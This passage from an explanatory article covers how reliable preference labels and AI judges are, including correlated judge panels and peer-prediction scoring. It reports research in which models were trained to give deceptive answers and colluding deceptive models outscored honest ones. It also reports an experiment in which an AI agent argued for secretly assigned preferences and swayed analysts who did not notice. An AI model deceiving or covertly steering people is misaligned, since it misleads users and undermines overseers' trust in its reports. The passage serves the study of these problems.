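Zhang, Wang and colleagues also found that their ordinary reward models predicted similar gaps for pairs that divided raters and pairs that didn't, even when trained on all the labels. A version that predicted a distribution of scores was much better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, gaining 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

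Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried a cheaper approach for datasets with only one label per pair. They asked a language model to judge each pair ten times and used the split to set a margin. A 10–0 split gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 split gives 0.6 and a 5–5 split gives 0. Training then pushes the reward model's scores for the two responses further apart when the margin is larger. On two datasets that the reward model had not trained on, its correlation with people's preferences rose from 0.377 to 0.488. On datasets it had trained on, the correlation barely changed, from 0.734 to 0.749.

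The "preferences" in that test were averages of three people's guesses about how many people out of ten would choose each answer. The researchers considered this more reliable than asking three people for their own choices, which is plausible, since three votes can't show a 70–30 split. But if the three people misjudge what others like, a reward model scores well by making the same mistake. In the kitten experiment, people who were asked to guess what others would choose greatly overestimated the favorite's lead.

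All of these methods preserve whatever spread is in the labels. If half the raters are guessing, a soft label of 80% faithfully records the guess. A developer who knew that a share $g$ of raters always chose the expected answer could work back to the honest share:

$$p_{\text{honest}} = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - g}{1 - g}$$

With 80% of the labels for A and half the raters guessing, this gives (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 60%. But the developer can't infer $g$ from the labels alone, because the same 80% could come from honest raters who split 80–20, or from a group in which three quarters are guessing and 20% prefer A. To tell these apart, the developer would need private ratings of the same pairs from raters on flat pay.

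## AI models as raters

AI models now supply many of the ratings that people used to give. Ding (2026) writes in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that companies increasingly use AI judges by default to evaluate AI systems, often in panels of several models. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that developers also use these judges' verdicts as rewards in training.

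Developers usually choose AI judges by how closely their ratings match human ratings. If the human raters were guessing what others would say, developers will favor judges that reproduce those guesses, even though AI judges aren't paid bonuses for agreeing with other raters.

### Checking AI judges against people

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 AI judges with human annotators on 1,994 samples. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities, such as novelty and importance. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and scores from the AI model GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts' at 0.59. The researchers took this as support for using the model as a judge. It is reasonable evidence that the model can stand in for one more expert, but it doesn't show that the experts were right. The model fell short only on soundness, which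 was also the quality the experts agreed on least.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, criticize the usual checks of whether a model can replace human raters for relying on majority labels and lacking a clear pass mark. Their test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items. It sets aside one person at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees more closely with the others, with some allowance for the model's lower cost. They tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them.

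A model can do well on this test by predicting the popular answer. When opinion splits 60–40, as in the earlier examples, two honest people agree 52% of the time. A model that always names the more popular output agrees with an honest person 60% of the time. If half the people start guessing what the majority will say, the model's agreement rate rises to 80%, although the model hasn't changed.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the developer needs. The model works well for finding out which answer most people prefer, but a developer who wants independent judgments of quality may get only predictions of what raters would say. Calderon and colleagues offer versions of the test that compare the model with a single expert or give weight to minority opinions, which would suit some other uses better.

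### Predicting how people will divide

An AI judge could still be useful for matters of taste if it could report how people's opinions split. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether models can do this on five datasets with several human labels per item. The labels covered hate speech, three kinds of emotion, and which of two chatbot replies was more helpful. They compared 60 setups that varied the model's size, its way of reasoning, whether it was given examples of human splits, and how it expressed its estimate.

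In half the setups, researchers asked the model directly what share of people would choose a label. In the other half, they asked it ten times which label people were most likely to choose and counted the answers. Asking directly gave a closer estimate of the split in more than 92% of comparisons. This makes sense because a model that knows 60% of people prefer the first reply should name that reply all ten times, which makes the split look like 100–0.

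Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary chatbots with reasoning models built from the same base models but trained on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics. On the most contested items, where at least a third of people chose the less popular label, the reasoning models estimated the split more closely than the ordinary ones in only 18% of comparisons. Asking the ordinary models to think step by step improved their estimates on these items in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. The researchers suspect that training on questions with a single right answer made the estimates worse.

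These percentages show how often one setup beat another, not by how much, and the models are well behind today's. Showing the models examples of how human raters had split generally improved their estimates for hate speech, but made them worse in every comparison for chatbot replies, which is a warning for anyone who wants to use AI judges in place of raters.

### When judges share their mistakes

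*LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research center at the National University of Singapore, reports that AI judges recognized over 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. If one output in ten is wrong, such a judge can be right about 89% of the time while approving three quarters of the errors. A majority vote among several judges helped only slightly, so AICET proposed letting a minority of judges veto an output.

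Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, published in August 2026, explains why agreement among a large majority of LLM judges can be weak evidence. If eight of ten judges call a passage relevant, their votes may be independent, or the judges may share a prompt, a model family or a blind spot.

Suppose five judges label responses as harmful or harmless, the two labels are equally common, and each judge is right 80% of the time. Three of them come from one model family and always vote alike. On one response, those three vote "harmless" and the other two vote "harmful". If all five were independent, the odds would be 4 to 1 that the response was harmless. But the three matching votes provide only as much evidence as one vote, so the odds are 4 to 1 that it is harmful.

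| Five judges, each right 80% of the time | How the company counts votes | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | Simple majority | 94% |
| Three always vote alike | Simple majority | 80% |
| Three always vote alike | The three share one vote | 90% |

With a simple majority, the three matching judges win every vote, so the company pays for five judges and gets the accuracy of one.

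Real judges overlap only partly. A standard formula in statistics gives the number of independent judges whose average vote would be as reliable as that of $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.8 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 2.

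Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, the paper behind the Amazon article, estimate the overlap from the votes themselves. They use an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose neighbors tend to line up. If each vote $J_j$ is 1 or 0 and the true label is $y$, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

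$$\exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} J_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} J_j J_k\Big)$$

The number $h_j$ describes how readily judge $j$ votes 1 when the true label is $y$. The number $W_{jk}$ is positive if judges $j$ and $k$ vote 1 together more often than their separate tendencies would explain. Two judges who agree only because both are accurate therefore don't count as overlapping.

The method needs no human labels. It starts with rough settings, estimates how likely each item is to have the label 1, uses those estimates to update the settings, and repeats. In the simpler version, the overlap between judges is the same whatever the true label is. The result is still a weighted vote, but judges who mostly repeat one another get less weight.

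The second version lets the overlap depend on the true label. Suppose judges split on harmless responses but all vote the same way on harmful ones, sometimes wrongly. A unanimous vote of "harmless" is then evidence that the response is harmful. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that, in such cases, a method that treats judges as independent can keep mislabeling a fixed share of responses no matter how many judges are added, even if each judge is right more often than not. The best possible method makes almost no errors with enough judges.

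Amazon's researchers tried both versions with ten AI judges on three tasks:

| Task | Simple majority | Votes weighted by reliability | Adjusted for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a retrieved passage relevant? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Is a summary good? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

Amazon Science describes the improvement over weighted voting as 9–14%. That is a relative figure, equal to about 7 to 10 percentage points, which is still a lot for a method that needs no new votes. The last column gives the better-performing version for each task, so it slightly overstates the method's performance. The advantage appeared only when there were enough judges and items to estimate the overlap.

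Companies could apply the same method to human raters. It might show that raters who trained together, or who consult the same chatbot, provide less evidence than the same number of independent raters would. But because the method uses only the votes, it can't detect a guess that every rater shares.

### Scoring models against one another

Another approach scores each model by how much its answers reveal about other models' answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, adapts peer prediction, the family of payment rules discussed earlier, to evaluating and training AI models. One model, the source, answers a question, and so does another, the target. A third model, called the expert, estimates how likely the target's answer was, first without seeing the source's answer and then with it. The source scores

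$$\ln \frac{P(\text{target's answer} \mid \text{source's answer})}{P(\text{target's answer})}$$

If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 40%, the source scores ln 4, or about 1.39. If a misleading answer lowers the estimate from 10% to 5%, the source scores about −0.69. A stock reply that leaves the estimate unchanged scores zero. The models take turns as source and target.

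This differs from rewarding agreement, because a model that solves a tricky problem can earn points by helping the expert predict a weaker model's mistakes, even though the two models' answers differ.

The researchers prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs about how answers relate to one another, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher average reward. They also prove that honesty is approximately an equilibrium when the models' beliefs differ within limits, provided there are many participants and experts, all from the same population. Both theorems consider one model deceiving alone, not several colluding.

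To test the method in training, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and the training used no answer key. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

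Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when they were over 100 times the expert's size. The researchers argue that a weak expert can't solve the problem alone, so it relies more on the source's answer, and a misleading answer hurts its prediction more. Scores on single questions are noisy, though. Depending on the combination of expert and participant, the honest copy of a model outscored the deceptive copy on 44% to 81% of questions.

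The main danger is that models may agree for reasons other than truth. In one test with four participants, the deceptive models earned more than the honest ones once they made up at least half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest models still earned more when the group was evenly divided, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Similarity among the honest models can't fully explain their advantage, because the method still worked with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three different families.

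A mistake that all the models learned from the same texts would be harder to catch. A model that sincerely repeats it helps the expert predict the other models' answers, so it earns a good score. The results by subject also suggest caution. The correlation between peer prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities, and in general knowledge it was −0.56, meaning that higher scores went with lower accuracy. The method was therefore strongest in subjects where developers can often check answers by other means.

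### Analysts who followed an AI agent

AI models can also influence ratings when raters consult them, as some of OpenAI's contractors did against the rules. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) summarizes an experiment with data analysts that shows how strong this influence can be.

In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), fifty professionals spent about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. They had to estimate how well an advisory program had worked for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend expanding or ending the program. This involved four decisions, each with two defensible options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs, and whether large farms should count for more than small ones. A coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favor on each decision, and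 the agent made the best honest case for it.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if its preference made no difference. The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always predicting the more common recommendation.

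Many participants may not have formed a view before seeing the agent's. On 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study. But even when people had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched.

Afterwards, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Raters who are asked how much they rely on AI may therefore answer sincerely but report far too little.

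Nobody paid these analysts for agreeing with the agent, and some may have found its arguments convincing. Their behavior is closer to herding than to guessing what unseen colleagues will say. It can still produce agreement, as a shared chatbot could among OpenAI's contractors. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If two people each independently follow the same advice 86% of the time, they agree on 76% of choices between two options. A majority vote of three such people matches the agent's advice 95% of the time.

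Checks on AI judges could also become circular if raters consult the model being tested. Suppose raters follow a model's verdicts 86% of the time. If the developer later tests that model as a judge against the raters' labels, it will agree with 86% of them, however poor its verdicts are.

The analysts were not rating outputs, though, and their agent was instructed to argue for one side. They knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and neither option was wrong. The outputs that raters compare often contain obvious errors, which raters might notice whatever an AI model advises. But a rater with five minutes per task has less time to question the advice than an analyst with an hour.

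In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) used a design that would suit a study of raters. They gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, told them that either a person or an AI model had assigned the score, and let them revise it. A rating company that planted false labels on gold questions, as suggested earlier, could tell some raters that the labels came from a colleague and others that they came from an AI model.
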